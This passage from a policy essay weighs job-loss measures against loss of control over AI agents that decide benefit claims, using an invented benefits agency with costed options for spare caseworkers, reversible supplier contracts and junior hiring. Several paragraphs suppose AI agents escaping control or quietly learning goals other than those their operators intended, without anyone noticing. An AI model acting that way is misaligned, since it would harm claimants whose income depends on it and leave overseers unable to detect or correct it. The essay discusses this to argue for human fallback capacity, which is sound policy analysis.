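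Skilled staff are the most valuable part of the package if control fails, but reskilling courses may teach the wrong skill. If the programming experiment is any guide, ten caseworkers who know the law on sickness payments would be more useful to the benefits agency as supervisors than ten with a certificate in AI literacy. FE News' *Milburn puts Colleges at the Centre of Youth Transition*, an opinion piece on a British report about young people out of work, argues that colleges will have to teach learners to check and correct AI-assisted work in their own trade. It criticizes the report for not specifying how their teachers will learn to do so.

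People also acquire that kind of skill in junior jobs. The American task force warned that automation could remove the routine work through which junior employees learn, and it proposed paid entry-level residencies. Its aim was to help workers, but a benefits agency that hires no juniors this year will also have few experienced caseworkers in ten years to supervise its AI agents or take over their work.

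In the invented agency, each caseworker costs about 4,400 a month, so keeping 100 more than the agents need would cost about 440,000 a month, more than a fifth of the savings. In an emergency, the extra staff would cut each caseworker's load from 4,000 claimants to about 1,300. Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely the managers think an emergency is.

A reversible contract lets the agency leave at short notice and get its records back in a form that another supplier or a person can use. It should also require the supplier to announce any change of model. Such a contract is useful even when AI is perfectly obedient, because suppliers raise their prices or go bankrupt. In Slow Burn, the British scenario with the fewest surprises, a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups. But a right to leave does little for an agency that has dismissed everyone who could do the work,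 so the agency also needs the spare staff.

Employees can also warn of trouble in advance if asked. Canadian unions wanted employers to notify them before deploying AI systems and to retrain workers displaced by AI. According to HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, neither demand appears in Canada's final strategy. In the benefits office, an experienced caseworker might have pointed out before the launch that the claimants who never appeal are often those with the strongest cases.

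### The case for the usual package

Job loss from AI is close at hand and statisticians can measure employment, but no comparable data exist for loss of control. Work Shift reports that, in an updated Stanford study, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of similarly aged workers in less exposed ones. The gap had been 13% a year earlier. The *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* from techUK, the British technology industry association, notes that a quarter of the cyber security jobs advertised in 2022 were open to people with under a year of experience, compared with only 16% in 2025.

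The advantage is smaller than it looks, because nobody has established how much of the change AI caused. The Stanford researchers could not say whether AI was driving the pattern, and the American task force found no mass unemployment from AI in current data. Still, a minister who responds to a measured fall in hiring has better evidence, even if its cause is in doubt, than one who acts on a guess about future agents.

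Labour ministries also have no authority over AI developers. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how it monitors AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western replied for the department on 30 November, mentioning £23 million for a new institute on the economics of AI, free AI training for every adult, and support for more than 400,000 young people. He didn't mention the control of AI systems, which is unsurprising because the department can't tell an American company how to train a model, and Britain has the AI Security Institute to study such questions.

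But the department pays benefits to millions of people and decides what an AI system may do with their claims, so that part of control is within its remit. On the day of Western's answer, the prime minister told MPs about the AI-assisted attack that had forced some of the department's services offline. That attack was misuse, and the department will no doubt spend money on preventing another. It is less clear whether the department would notice if its own systems had learned to do something other than what it intended.

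Slow adoption also has drawbacks, which advocates of safeguards sometimes overlook. In the invented agency, if the agents work as intended, keeping all the caseworkers forgoes 48 million over two years that could go to claimants. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in Britain, and Canada is counting on its strategy for an extra C$200 billion of economic growth. These are reasons not to ban agents from public services, but they are much weaker reasons to oppose a pilot that lasts a few months or a contract that an agency can end.

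Rachel Lipson, a researcher on workforce policy who advised the Biden administration, makes the most persuasive general argument for acting now. If the shock to jobs proves limited, she writes, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". Apprenticeships and better links between colleges and employers fit that description quite well, even if control of AI fails, although she concedes that training can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. The argument doesn't apply to AI agents that can stop a person's income, because a mistake there may do serious harm.
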